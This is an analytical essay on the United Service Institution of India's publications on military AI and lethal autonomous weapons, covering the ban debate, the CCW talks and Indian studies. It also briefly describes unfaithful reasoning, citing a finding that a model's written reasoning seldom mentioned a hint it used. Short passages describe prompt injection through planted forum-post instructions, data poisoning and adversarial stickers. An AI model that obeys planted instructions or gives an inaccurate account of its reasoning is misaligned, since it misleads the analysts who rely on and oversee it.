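# The United Service Institution of India on military AI and autonomous weapons

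## What the institution is and what it has produced on military AI

The United Service Institution of India (USI) is a think tank in New Delhi that works on defence and national security. Colonel Charles Metcalfe MacGregor, an officer of the British Indian Army, founded it in Simla in 1870 on the model of a similar body in London. It began by holding lectures, debating military subjects and publishing a journal. After independence it tried to continue as a joint institution for India and Pakistan. According to Singh (2020), in *A Glimpse of USI*, the journal's four issues of 1948 had both countries' flags on the cover, but Pakistan did not accept the arrangement, and USI returned to its old form in 1949. It moved to Delhi in 1953 and into its present building in 1996.

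USI membership is mainly for serving and retired armed forces officers, serving and retired senior civil servants of the central government, and cadets of the service academies. Since 1992, academics and journalists have been able to join as associate members, who cannot vote and are limited to 100 places. In 2019, USI added a ten-year membership for other civilians interested in defence. USI has grown from 215 members in its first year to more than 15,000.

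The journal is now a peer-reviewed quarterly. WorldCat's catalogue entry for the *Journal of the United Service Institution of India* gives its first year as 1871; other accounts give 1872. Articles may run to 3,000 words, which seldom leaves room for much evidence. Serving or retired officers write most of them, and in the first issue of 2026 they wrote or co-wrote ten of the thirteen new articles. The journal appears under the authority of USI's Council, but Singh notes that the articles express their authors' views, not the institution's. Serving officers must also comply with official publication rules before submitting anything, so retired officers can write more freely.

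### Ties to the armed forces and the government

USI is legally a private society, and President APJ Abdul Kalam declined to become its patron in 2002 because he did not want to be associated with non-government bodies. Yet its governing Council has eleven serving officials alongside fourteen elected members, all retired officers or diplomats, according to the front matter of USI's *The Journal of the United Service Institution of India* (2026). The Chief of Integrated Defence Staff presides over the Council, and the vice chiefs of the army, navy and air force are its vice presidents. The Defence Secretary, who is the defence ministry's senior civil servant, and a foreign ministry official also have seats. Singh, who worked at USI from 1991 to 2015, maintains that it has kept its "traditional autonomy" while working closely with the services. That is an insider's judgement, though the elected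 members do outnumber the officials.

USI's funding is harder to establish. Three prime ministers gave it a total of 31 million rupees from the National Defence Fund, a fund of public donations, towards a building that cost 51 million. The three services, the foreign ministry and the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's military research agency, endowed its first research chairs. Yet in February 2025 the head of USI, Major General BK Sharma, asked each member for 10,000 rupees. The Wire's *What's Up With India's Defence Think Tanks* reports that he wrote in his letter that USI, unlike other think tanks, had received no funding from the ministry or the service headquarters despite repeated requests, and lived mainly on fees and projects. Both accounts can be true if the state paid for buildings and endowments but not for running costs. Some of the project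 income presumably still comes from the state, since USI does contract studies for government bodies.

Delhi's other defence institutes have steadier official backing. The defence ministry funds the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), the army backs the Centre for Land Warfare Studies (CLAWS), and the joint staff backs the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies (CENJOWS). In January 2025, the defence and foreign ministries held a three-day seminar on military AI and autonomous weapons at MP-IDSA, with a restricted session on the last day. MP-IDSA's booklet of the event is *India's Approach to AI in the Military Domain and Emerging Technologies* (2025). But official backing does not make an institute's papers official. CLAWS's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in the Indian Army* (2025), for example, has a disclaimer that separates its contents from the views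 of the government, the army and CLAWS itself.

### The centres that handle AI

Two of USI's centres do most of its work on AI. The older is the Centre for Strategic Studies and Simulation, which dates from 2005 and grew out of a research centre approved ten years earlier. It runs war games for staff colleges, publishes papers and a strategic yearbook, and holds talks with foreign institutes. Bhadauria (2020), in *The Centre for Strategic Studies and Simulation (CS3)*, writes that serving officers spend one or two years of study leave there researching subjects that the service headquarters want studied, and that USI publishes the results as books.

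The other is the Centre for Emerging Technology and Atma Nirbhar Bharat. Atma Nirbhar Bharat, Hindi for "self-reliant India", is the government's slogan for making more goods, including arms, in India. Major General Pawan Anand (Retd) directs the centre. Its board in 2026 included the officers responsible for capability and force planning in the army, navy, air force and joint staff, and the director of a DRDO laboratory. Such a board seems unlikely to seek out arguments against new weapons, but there is no sign that it vets what the centre's authors write. Lieutenant General RS Panwar (Retd), USI's most prolific author on autonomous weapons, also sits on the board. The centre also runs a USI cyber centre with the CyberPeace Foundation, a non-profit. Sanjay Seth, the junior defence minister, inaugurated the cyber centre's second phase in August 2024.

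Neither Singh nor Bhadauria, writing for USI's 150th anniversary in 2020, mentions artificial intelligence or a centre for emerging technology. Individual members had taken up AI by then, but USI did not yet include it when describing itself.

### Autonomous weapons and the law

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, possibly killing people. States have not agreed on a definition, and much of the debate is about which weapons it should cover. The definition used here excludes a drone that flies itself to a point on a map but waits for a person to pick the target. It includes a munition that circles over an area, finds a radar by its signal and dives on it without human approval, if the attack could kill people.

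International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to rifles. Three parts of it recur in USI's publications. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. A gunner who sees one lorry taking shells to the front and another taking bread to a village may fire only on the first. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage sought, so a pilot may not flatten a crowded market to kill one sentry there.

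The Martens Clause is a treaty provision that appeals to the principles of humanity and the public conscience where no specific rule applies. Under the clause, the lack of a treaty naming a weapon does not mean that the weapon is permitted. Lawyers disagree about how much the clause can prohibit on its own.

States discuss these issues mainly in a group of governmental experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the CCW expert group). The convention already restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The group has met since 2017 and works by consensus, so a single state can hold up an agreement.

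### The output from 2018 to 2026

Indian interest in the question is older than the expert group. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2016), an American think tank, noted that Pakistan had already called for a pre-emptive ban and suggested that autonomous weapons could help India check infiltration across its borders. In 2018 Panwar, who had commanded the army's telecommunications engineering college, wrote a USI monograph, *Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, which argues against a ban. Other Indian institutes published on the subject in the same year. MP-IDSA published an occasional paper by Pant, *Future Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*, and the CLAWS journal published *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Forces*, a survey by another retired general, Mallick (2018).

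Some of the same people contribute to more than one Delhi institute, so treating the institutes' publications as independent would count some views twice. PK Mallick later guided a USI study by Brigadier Pawan Bhardwaj on AI at the tactical level. Bhardwaj first presented the study in September 2023, according to USI's *Brig Pawan Bhardwaj's First Scholars Presentation*, and finished it in April 2024, the date on the slides in *Final Presentation on Employment of AI at Tactical Level* (Mallick 2024). Ajey Lele of MP-IDSA was the outside discussant at both presentations.

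By 2024 USI's people were also taking part in international talks. USI's *Panel Discussion* records a session with foreign experts on risks in military AI. It also records that Anand took part that September in the South Korea summit on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM), one of a series of intergovernmental meetings. In 2025 USI shifted its attention for a while to civilian matters. It turned a lecture by S Krishnan, the top civil servant in the electronics and information technology ministry, into an occasional paper on AI and governance. USI's *Scholar Presentation under Shri Abhay Tripathi Chair of Excellence* describes a framework for using AI in public administration, which a research scholar presented that December.

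Companies have also used USI as a platform. Before the India AI Impact Summit of 2026, USI held a closed-door roundtable with the Russian cybersecurity firm Kaspersky and the AI Knowledge Consortium. Anand moderated, and participants came from the National Security Council Secretariat and the defence cyber agency. IT Voice's *Kaspersky, the United Services Institution of India, and the AI Knowledge Consortium* lists the subjects as threat detection, incident reporting and baseline standards. These concern protecting AI systems from attack and have little to do with weapons that choose targets. The article's claim that the discussion will "directly inform" the summit's outcomes is worded like a press release. The military application was clearer in USI's *Seminar on AI Enabled Gyro Stabilized Gimbal Sights*, where the company HC Robotics presented stabilised sights that use AI to sharpen images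 and may help to detect and identify targets.

USI also made AI the theme of two essay competitions in 2026. For the *Lieutenant General PS Bhagat Memorial Essay Competition 2026*, it invited officers, scholars and students to write up to 5,000 words on the challenges of military leadership "in the Artificial Intelligence World" by 15 June. USI set AI's role in making the Indian forces more effective as the topic for its Gold Medal competition, which goes back to a prize first awarded in 1872. Entry was largely restricted to officers and officials, and the deadline was 15 September.

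The two notices deserve more attention than competition rules usually get, because USI issued them in its own name and the authors' disclaimer does not cover them. In both, USI insists on human judgement and command responsibility, and treats the adoption of AI as settled. In the Bhagat notice, it explicitly takes the use of AI in coming wars as given and asks only how commanders can adopt it responsibly. An entrant could still argue for keeping AI out of some decisions, under the suggested heading on ethical dilemmas, but that would go against the direction of the question.

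USI's occasional papers, a series of short studies, may indicate when its interest in AI began. USI's online list in October 2026 had about sixty papers, the earliest from 2016. Only three titles mention artificial intelligence: the 2025 Krishnan lecture and two 2026 papers, one on open-source intelligence and one on confidence-building measures.

That count is correct, but it proves little about 2018 to 2020, since the list has only five papers from those years. The absence of the term from the titles of the twenty-five papers published over the next four years is stronger evidence. Titles are still a poor guide to contents. Bhardwaj published *Empowering Commanders for Tomorrow* in 2023, the year in which he was presenting his research on AI, but a title search for the term would miss this paper even if it discusses AI. Panwar's monograph is not in the count because it belongs to another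 series. The count shows that AI became a headline subject of this series in 2025, but not when USI's authors began to think about it.

### AI in the journal

Three successive issues of the journal, from October 2025 to June 2026, contain four articles mainly about AI. The journal published 31 issues between January 2018 and September 2025, so these three can't establish a trend by themselves, but they give an idea of the range of topics. Colonel Ashish Nagaich and Gopal Bhushan wrote a primer for officers who equate AI with chatbots. According to the editor's summary, they want readers to know the wider family of models and the specialised jobs each can do. Colonel Harmeet Singh and Anurag Jaiswal wrote about how an enemy could hack AI-enabled defences against drones. The April to June contents list (USI, 2026) includes an article by Commander V Srivatsan on "strategic blindness" in AI-enabled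 warfare.

In the fourth article, *Metal Minds and Machine Soldiers*, Colonel Vikas Yadav (2025), a retired infantry officer, writes directly about autonomous weapons and wants some of them banned. He starts from Operation Sindoor, India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025, and describes the Harop, a munition that loiters over an area before it strikes, as selecting targets autonomously during the operation. His sources for this are newspaper articles, which are weak evidence of whether a person or a machine chose the targets.

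Yadav uses the standard classification of human control over weapons. With a human "in the loop", the weapon finds and tracks targets and a person decides whether to engage. With a human "on the loop", the weapon decides for itself but a person can intervene. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene. Yadav adds that what makes a system autonomous is the freedom people give it, not its intelligence. A crude weapon can therefore be more autonomous than a sophisticated one.

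He then uses the Collingridge dilemma to argue for early regulation. The dilemma is that by the time governments understand a new technology well, it has become hard to steer. Yadav thinks AI weapons are still in the early phase and concludes that delay is riskier than regulating now. On the law, he argues that AI may fail to tell military targets from civilians in complex surroundings, that it cannot fully make the judgements proportionality requires, and that deploying it without agreed norms may violate the Martens Clause. He cites no trial or incident to support these claims. Elsewhere in the article he expects AI-guided munitions to make strikes more precise and reduce harm to civilians. These views could both be true, because AI might fail on a crowded street but hit an isolated radar precisely. He proposes restricting autonomous operations in populated areas unless they are under strict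 human control, which suggests he recognises that the risk depends on the setting.

Yadav wants states to ban fully autonomous "Kill without Consent" weapons worldwide and regulate everything short of that. People would approve the limits of each mission beforehand and be able to override the weapon during it. The weapon would abort if its confidence in identifying the target fell below a set level, and there would be an audit log afterwards.

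The override conflicts with one of the advantages Yadav claims for autonomy, that it works when the enemy has cut the communication link. His leading example is Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web of June 2025, in which AI reportedly guided drones that had lost their control signals to Russian aircraft. No one can override a drone in flight once it has lost its signal. Either his rule forbids the use he finds most impressive, or approval before launch has to count as consent, in which case the ban covers much less than its name suggests.

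## The case against banning autonomous weapons

The first part of Panwar's 2018 monograph is about whether states should ban LAWS. USI describes it as presenting the competing arguments "with clarity and balance". Panwar reports the case for a ban but argues against it on two independent grounds. He says a ban would forbid too much, because some uses of these weapons are lawful and militarily valuable, and that it could not work even if states wanted one.

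### Three scenarios

Panwar argues from three cases. He accepts the use of autonomous weapons in the first two, where a commander sends a swarm of armed drones to find and destroy enemy tanks in 100 square kilometres of desert, and where the weapons strike the enemy's logistics sites. He rejects their use in the third, where a drone sets off hours ahead of the attack to find and kill terrorists living among civilians.

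The cases differ in how much the machine would have to work out for itself. A tank is a military object wherever it stands, it looks like little else, and in an empty desert there is nobody nearby to hit by mistake. A supply depot doesn't move, so the commander can study it before launch and weigh the likely harm to civilians who work there or live nearby. A terrorist is harder to identify, because a farmer may carry a rifle and the target may not. The commander also approves the mission on what he knows of the village that morning, and a crowd may have gathered by the time the drone arrives. The drone would therefore have to apply distinction and proportionality on its own.

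Panwar treats distinction as not applicable in the desert, since there are no civilians to distinguish. This is a legal mistake because distinction applies to every attack, but it is a smaller mistake than it looks because an attacker can easily comply in an empty desert. Someone still has to establish that the desert is empty, however, and civilians can enter it after launch. The Thar, on India's border with Pakistan, is one of the most densely populated deserts in the world.

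Surrendering crews are a different problem, because distinction in the narrow sense does not protect them. A soldier who climbs out of his tank with his hands up is still a combatant, but a separate rule forbids attackers to target anyone whom they recognise, or should recognise, as having surrendered or as too badly wounded to fight. A drone that identifies tanks by their shape and heat will miss signs of surrender or injury unless its designers have provided for them. Panwar's defenders could rightly answer that an artillery shell misses them too, and that the law does not oblige gunners to give the enemy a chance to surrender, but a drone, unlike a shell, has a camera that could show these signs. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to an American drone that was spotting for a battleship's guns, and its operators could see them doing so on video. Had the drone been armed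 and autonomous, the soldiers' lives would have depended on whether its software recognised the surrender.

Panwar also had to address Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), which argues for a pre-emptive ban. It rebuts 16 arguments against one, according to a Human Rights Watch press release (2016). By Panwar's account, *Making the Case* replies that scenarios like his are narrow constructs, with the facts chosen so that the weapon is lawful.

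For an Indian general, the desert case is realistic. In December 1971, Indian aircraft destroyed much of a Pakistani tank column in the open at Longewala, in the Thar. But the Indian army has since spent far more years fighting militants among civilians in Kashmir, which is much closer to the third scenario. An army that buys a swarm for the desert will also have it available in Kashmir, and some commander there will want to use it. So the Human Rights Watch reply does little to weaken the scenarios themselves, but it is a stronger objection to the inference that if a weapon is lawful in one scenario, states should not ban it.

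Even so, the reply depends on a prediction about how armies will behave. Armies already have heavy artillery that they are allowed to fire across a desert but not into a village, and some follow this rule better than others.

### Who decides to kill

Campaigners for a ban usually appeal to meaningful human control, a disputed standard for how much say a person must have over a weapon's use of force. Human Rights Watch objects to weapons that would select and attack targets without such control "over individual attacks". Panwar responds with what he calls group select, in which the commander chooses a set of targets before launch and the weapon then picks individual targets within it. On this view, a person has already decided to kill, and the weapon only determines details such as which drone hits which tank.

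This argument has considerable merit. A gunner who shells an enemy position does not choose which soldier dies, yet nobody attributes that choice to the shell. The laws of war also allow some attacks on groups. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids bombarding several clearly separate military targets as if they were one, but only in a town or a similar concentration of civilians. The rule would not stop a commander from treating a tank formation in open desert as a single target. India has not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards this rule as binding on every state.

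The weakness of group select is that the commander describes the targets instead of listing them. "Tanks in this square" covers any tank there when the drones arrive. A tank moving at 40 kilometres an hour crosses a square ten kilometres on each side, or 100 square kilometres, in fifteen minutes. Half an hour after launch, the swarm may find different tanks from the ones the commander had in mind.

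Group select also does not rule out the third scenario, because "armed men in this village" is a set that a commander could choose before launch. Panwar's acceptable cases are acceptable because a sensor can reliably tell what belongs to the set, the commander chose it recently, and few other people are nearby. Group select may establish who is responsible for a strike, but whether that person had enough control over it depends on these other facts.

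### Old weapons and new software

Panwar also argues that autonomy is a continuum, with no clear line on which to base a ban. A homing missile steers itself to a target that a pilot picked. Some ships carry guns that fire on incoming missiles by themselves once the crew has switched them on. A swarm that hunts tanks is further along the same scale.

He adds that autonomy need not involve AI at all. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar munition that engineers could build long before modern machine learning. It still fits common definitions of LAWS, including the one that Bhatt and Bharadwaj used for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024. A ban on AI weapons would not cover the Harpy, but a ban on weapons that select and engage targets would, along with other weapons that armies have owned for decades and are unlikely to give up.

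This shows that a ban would need a careful definition, but not that such a definition is impossible. Governments often set limits on things that vary by degree, such as driving speed. In 2021, the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restrict the rest by type of target, area and duration. Those rules would probably permit the Harpy and the desert swarm. They would prohibit the hunt for terrorists, and lawyers might disagree about the depots. Although Panwar opposes a ban and the ICRC wants a partial one, they would sort his three cases in much the same way.

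Weapons that learn are harder to justify than the Harpy. Panwar holds that developers can keep them predictable. The simplest method is to finish the learning before deployment. Engineers train the system, freeze it, test it and issue the version they tested. This addresses the fear that a weapon will pick up new behaviour in the field, but nobody can foresee everything the weapon will do. A frozen system can be made to give the same output for the same input, but the enemy will supply inputs that the testers never tried. A few stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier read it as a speed limit sign, and an army trying to hide its tanks can do much more.

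Panwar also drew an analogy with self-driving cars, which in 2018 were mostly test vehicles with a person ready to take over. In 2026, Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, and its published figures show fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. People who doubted in 2018 that software could handle life-and-death decisions in traffic were too pessimistic.

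But Waymo succeeded under conditions not found in war. Its cars keep to areas it has mapped, its staff can advise a car that gets stuck, and it has more than a hundred million driverless miles on which to measure mistakes. Regulators can also intervene, as California did in October 2023 when it suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise within the month after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Armies have no comparable record of errors to learn from, and they face enemies who try to deceive their systems, which other drivers rarely do to a Waymo. Waymo's success supports the narrower conclusion that autonomy can be good enough for some bounded places long before it is good enough for all of them, which fits Panwar's method of arguing from cases.

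He also claims that autonomous weapons may save lives. An army that sends drones instead of tank crews puts fewer of its own soldiers in danger, and a precise strike may spare civilians. But most of that benefit does not require autonomy. A remotely piloted drone also keeps its crew out of danger, and a guided munition is just as precise when a person has picked the target. Autonomy adds speed, the ability to use more drones than there are operators, and the ability to carry on when the enemy jams the radio link. These advantages give an army good reasons to want autonomy, but it is much less clear that they would reduce deaths.

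### Why Panwar thinks a ban cannot work

A drone that can find, recognise and hit a tank may either show the tank to an operator and wait for approval, or attack without waiting. Panwar argues that turning the first kind into the second is trivial, because the engineers have already done the difficult work and only have to remove the pause. If a ban on LAWS allowed the first kind, states would be a small software change away from the second.

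A government could sign the ban, show inspectors a drone that needs human approval to attack, and switch off the approval step when a war began. Observers could not tell afterwards whether a person had approved an attack, because a wrecked tank looks the same either way.

This is hard to fault as a description of the technology. Investigators might find indirect evidence, such as a drone hitting a moving target where jamming had cut every link. They could settle the matter with the mission logs, but the army under suspicion holds them.

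An unverifiable ban may still be useful. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme in breach of it, which supports Panwar's case. But the CCW's 1995 protocol against blinding lasers has no inspectorate either, and states have largely kept to it. Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, though. A swarm that keeps fighting under jamming is worth far more to them, so states would be more tempted to break a ban on it.

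Instead of a ban, Panwar proposes a convention that would allow autonomous attacks in some scenarios and forbid them in others. This fits his three cases well, but it has the same verification problem. Suppose the convention allows autonomous attacks on tanks in the desert and forbids them on people in a village. After a strike on a village, investigators could find out where the munition fell and who died, but not whether an operator had approved the target, which would determine whether the strike broke the convention. In one respect the convention would be harder to police than a ban, because investigators might also need to know when the drone took off and what the commander knew about the civilians at that time.

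Panwar admits that his convention would change little in the field, which weakens his objection to a ban. If such a convention is still worth having, perhaps because it would influence how armies train and what they buy, then a ban that nobody can verify may be worth having for the same reasons. The difficulty of verification is therefore no reason to prefer his convention. His first argument, that a ban would forbid lawful and useful attacks, still stands, but it is much stronger against a total ban than against a partial one like the ICRC's.

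### The talks in Geneva

Panwar forecast that states would not agree on a ban, and by December 2026 they had not. In 2023, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts, states told the CCW expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair then drafted and revised a "rolling text". In September 2025, Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate from that text, and a year later more than 70 states took that view.

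Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported in early September that opposition from the United States and Russia had put agreement on international rules in doubt. The decision fell to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November. Before the conference met, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations.

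Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. He writes for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings is partly hearsay but detailed. At first, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets around all the operative parts to mark disputed wording. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

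ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the remaining agreement was to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. But the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", and The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented it as the start of a route to an agreement. The new process also runs by consensus, so Russia or the United States can still stop it.

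Panwar's forecast has held for eight years, but events have not confirmed his reason for thinking a ban unworkable. ABC News attributes Russian and American resistance to a wish for more freedom to develop these weapons, and states with that wish would have vetoed even a ban that inspectors could verify perfectly. The majority in Geneva wanted "prohibitions and restrictions", which would forbid some autonomous weapons or uses and regulate others, rather than the total ban that Panwar argued against. That approach is not far from his own convention, but it has so far met the same veto.

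Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Governments have done this before, with the treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could prove Panwar's forecast wrong without binding India or Pakistan.

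## The case for building military AI in India

In the second part of his monograph, Panwar argues that India would be vulnerable if it did not develop autonomous weapons. He saw early how fast the technology would move. In a January 2018 comment for MP-IDSA, which appears on IDSA's *R S Panwar* page, he judged that AI and robotics were at "an inflection point" after "decades of false starts", almost five years before ChatGPT was released.

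The argument from vulnerability builds on Panwar's view that no ban will hold. If India's rivals will have these weapons whatever India does, India cannot protect itself by abstaining. But that doesn't mean India needs the same weapons as its rivals. Indian officials said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones across the border on one night in May 2025. Against that many drones, a gun that selects its own targets has an obvious advantage over a crew that can deal with only a few at a time. The case for a swarm that crosses the border to hunt tanks is weaker, because India has other ways to destroy tanks, including piloted drones and artillery. Pakistan's generals can also make the same argument as Panwar, and anything India builds gives them another reason to build such weapons too.

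### Five classes of system

Panwar sorts the systems India might use into five classes, from "non-lethal and defensive" to "lethal, offensive and ethical". The classes seem to be ordered by how much harm a machine's wrong decision could do. A robot that defuses bombs would come near the start. In the last label, "ethical" presumably means that the weapons would have to make ethical judgements themselves, such as whether a man with a rifle is a militant or a farmer.

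One of his Indian examples is robot sentries on the Line of Control, the de facto border with Pakistan in Kashmir. Armed sentries may be harder to justify than a swarm sent into enemy territory, although they look easier to justify on this scale because they are lethal but defensive. India built much of its border fence some distance behind the line, and there are villages in front of it. Infiltrators tend to cross at night or in bad weather, when it is hardest to distinguish them on camera from a herder looking for a lost animal. South Korea has tried sentry guns beside its demilitarised zone, but very few civilians live there.

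The number of civilians nearby and how easily a sensor can recognise the target decided Panwar's three cases, but the five classes leave out both. An armed sentry in a Kashmiri village is more like his example of hunting terrorists than his example of a tank battle in the desert. An unarmed sentry that wakes a soldier would avoid the risk of a machine shooting civilians by mistake and still do most of an armed sentry's job.

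### Why India was behind

As evidence, Panwar cites the defence ministry's 2018 capability roadmap, which listed what the forces expected to buy over the following decade so that companies would know where to invest. He points out that the roadmap had 221 entries but never mentioned artificial intelligence or robotics. An entry for an unmanned aircraft could still involve a good deal of autonomy, but the roadmap gave companies no encouragement to hire machine-learning engineers for defence work.

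Panwar also blames DRDO, which he says had a poor record of delivering what the forces needed. DRDO opened a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Bengaluru in 1986, but it had difficulty turning research into equipment. The government approved the Tejas light fighter in 1983, and the air force formed its first Tejas squadron in 2016. In 2022 India's public auditor reported that 119 of the 178 DRDO projects it had examined missed their original deadlines. These figures support Panwar's general complaint, though they come mostly from hardware projects, and software can fail or succeed for other reasons.

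His other two complaints are that the procurement system shut out universities, where much of India's AI expertise was, and that the services put non-specialist officers in charge of technical projects for short tenures. A ten-year project whose head changes every two or three years will have four or five heads, each of whom has to learn the subject and may want to change the requirements. The services move officers around to prepare them for higher command, and an officer who stayed with one project for eight years might never be promoted again.

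### What Panwar wanted changed

USI's summary of the monograph lists stronger research, incentives for industry, structural reform and closer cooperation among soldiers, civilians and academics. Panwar proposes more specifically that the services write doctrine first, so they know how they plan to fight with AI before they buy it. He also proposes that they name lead agencies for the technology, staff project offices with specialists, and bring research under their own control.

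Writing doctrine first would stop the services from buying equipment that nobody knows how to use, but it is hard to write doctrine for a machine that no unit has tried. Ukrainian drone units worked out many of their tactics by using whatever they had and changing it every few weeks. It would probably be better to buy a few machines for trials, then write doctrine, then buy in bulk, than to follow Panwar's doctrine-first sequence.

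He wants the Corps of Signals and its college at Mhow, the Military College of Telecommunication Engineering, to lead the army's work on AI. He ran the college and, according to IDSA, was the corps's 57th Colonel Commandant, a ceremonial head, so he is hardly a neutral judge. But he also knows better than most what the college can do, and signals officers are a sensible choice because so much of military AI depends on networks and data.

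Giving the services control of research is the riskiest of the proposals. It would bring scientists closer to the people who will use their work. But by Panwar's own account, the services ran technical projects badly, assigning the wrong officers to them for too short a time. Giving the services the laboratories before they create the specialist offices he asks for could make matters worse.

### A survey of nine militaries

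Five years later, Brigadier Pawan Bhardwaj took up the narrower question at USI of how an army can use AI at the tactical level, where units fight the enemy directly. USI's report of his first presentation describes a "global scan" of the militaries of the United States, Britain, France, Australia, Turkey, Russia, China, Taiwan and Israel. The list omits Ukraine, although by September 2023 its army was learning about drones and software in battle as fast as any of them. A scan also tends to find what armies have bought or announced, and a researcher would need trials or candid accounts from the units concerned to find out what works.

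Bhardwaj's first finding was that armies need a "cross-functional team" of users and developers to design AI tools together. He also told the military to curate its own data and to define the output it wanted well before development began. This is good advice for a tool that recognises vehicles, because an army can specify how many tanks it must find, at what distance and with how many false alarms. It is less useful for generative AI, which produces text and images. Bhardwaj thought nobody yet fully understood the military effects of generative AI, and he recommended special exploratory work on it.

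Bhardwaj found that militaries used AI to study their adversaries continuously, including their daily routines, and to sort incoming data for commanders. They paired people with machines to add combat mass and put fewer soldiers at risk. They gave priority to autonomy for "critical times and spaces" in which humans would be too slow. This reason for autonomy is narrower than Panwar's, and it applies better to a gun that shoots down incoming drones than to a swarm looking for tanks. Bhardwaj also recommended small computers near the front, because a unit can lose its link to a distant data centre, and a security-conscious army may prefer not to use one.

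He wanted India to take part in international debates on AI governance and lethal systems, mainly to keep up with the "hopes, aspirations and fears" of partners and competitors.

China had become a central concern by the final presentation. Mallick, the study's guide, titled one of his slides "Elephant in the Room – China". USI's *Final Scholars Presentation* records a call to examine how AI could be used to respond to Chinese initiatives, including in countering misinformation. It also records a warning about data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data a system learns from. For example, a system trained on enough pictures of tanks labelled as lorries might mistake real tanks for lorries. The other recommendations are vague, such as that defence leaders should adopt AI "judiciously" and use it to replace outdated software at lower cost. A research intern wrote this summary, so the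 study itself may well be more precise.

Bhardwaj has also written a monograph on Chinese and Russian military AI. According to the publisher's description, India can learn from the two countries because it faces "almost similar challenges" of population, terrain and strategic priorities. Like them, India has mountains and long borders, but China has far more computing power and a much larger AI industry, and those differences matter more here than terrain.

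### What USI's authors asked for in 2026

The most detailed of the 2026 papers is about intelligence. Mallick (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, considers how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can help with open-source intelligence, which analysts draw from public material such as news, social media and commercial satellite pictures. Analysts have more of this material than they can read, much of it in languages they don't know, and a model can translate and summarise it in minutes. A battalion could also gather its own information about a town instead of waiting for a report from higher headquarters.

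Mallick acknowledges that a battalion commander might act on local AI output that contradicts what the intelligence agencies believe, a problem he calls "Analytical Drift". He also notes that analysts may trust a model's output because it is worded confidently. When a model blends many sources, it can be hard to tell where a claim came from. An enemy can also plant instructions in a forum post, and a model that processes the post may follow them and omit information from its summary.

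Mallick proposes two technical safeguards, and he expects too much of both. The first is to make a model fetch specific documents and cite them, which he says will ground its responses in "verifiable truth". Citations help an analyst check where a claim came from, but a model can accurately cite a forged document, and Mallick himself expects enemies to flood the internet with forgeries. The second is to have the model write out its reasoning so that an analyst can audit the logic. But Anthropic's researchers found in 2025 that when one of its models used a hint to reach an answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Mallick's other advice is better. He recommends keeping people reviewing the output, attacking the systems in exercises, and making sure that analysts can still do the work by hand.

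His largest demand is for sovereign AI. He wants states to develop their own foundation models, the large general models on which developers build specific tools, and to run them on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connections. His main reason is that a query sent to a foreign company's model can reveal what an army is interested in, even if the company never reads a classified document.

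This is a strong argument for running models on a closed network but a much weaker one for building them. An army can download a model that its developer has released and run it without sending data outside the network. Mallick's own examples, the American Defense Llama and the Chinese ChatBIT, are both adaptations of Llama, which Meta released. Even China's military researchers, with a large domestic AI industry to draw on, started from an American model. An army would have to test a downloaded model for hidden flaws, but it would have to test its own model too.

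Mallick is also inconsistent about commercial services. In his discussion of security he allows them for unclassified research and open-source work, but in his recommendations he calls them "inappropriate" for military open-source intelligence. The first position is more practical. The most sensitive part of open-source work is often the list of questions, so an army could use commercial tools for general reading and keep its questions about a planned operation on its own network.

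Mallick's example of the speed of AI offers a better reason for sovereignty. Citing open-source reporting, he writes that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, with the help of the Maven targeting system and Anthropic's Claude. The figure shows how fast the strikes were, but not how many of the targets were correctly chosen. Ikigai Law's *Defence Dispatch March 2026* (2026) connects the war with a public clash between Anthropic and the US government, and raises the question of who controls the use of such a model once it is part of a military system. If the American government can fall out with an American supplier, India would have even less influence over one.

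Mallick gives India less than two pages. He notes that little is publicly known about how its agencies use open sources, and names thirteen that would need them, from the foreign intelligence service to the tax authorities. He proposes that either the National Technical Research Organisation or the Intelligence Bureau take the lead and supervise a new body modelled on the American Open Source Enterprise. He says the rules for sharing information can come later, but they will probably be the hard part because thirteen agencies are involved.

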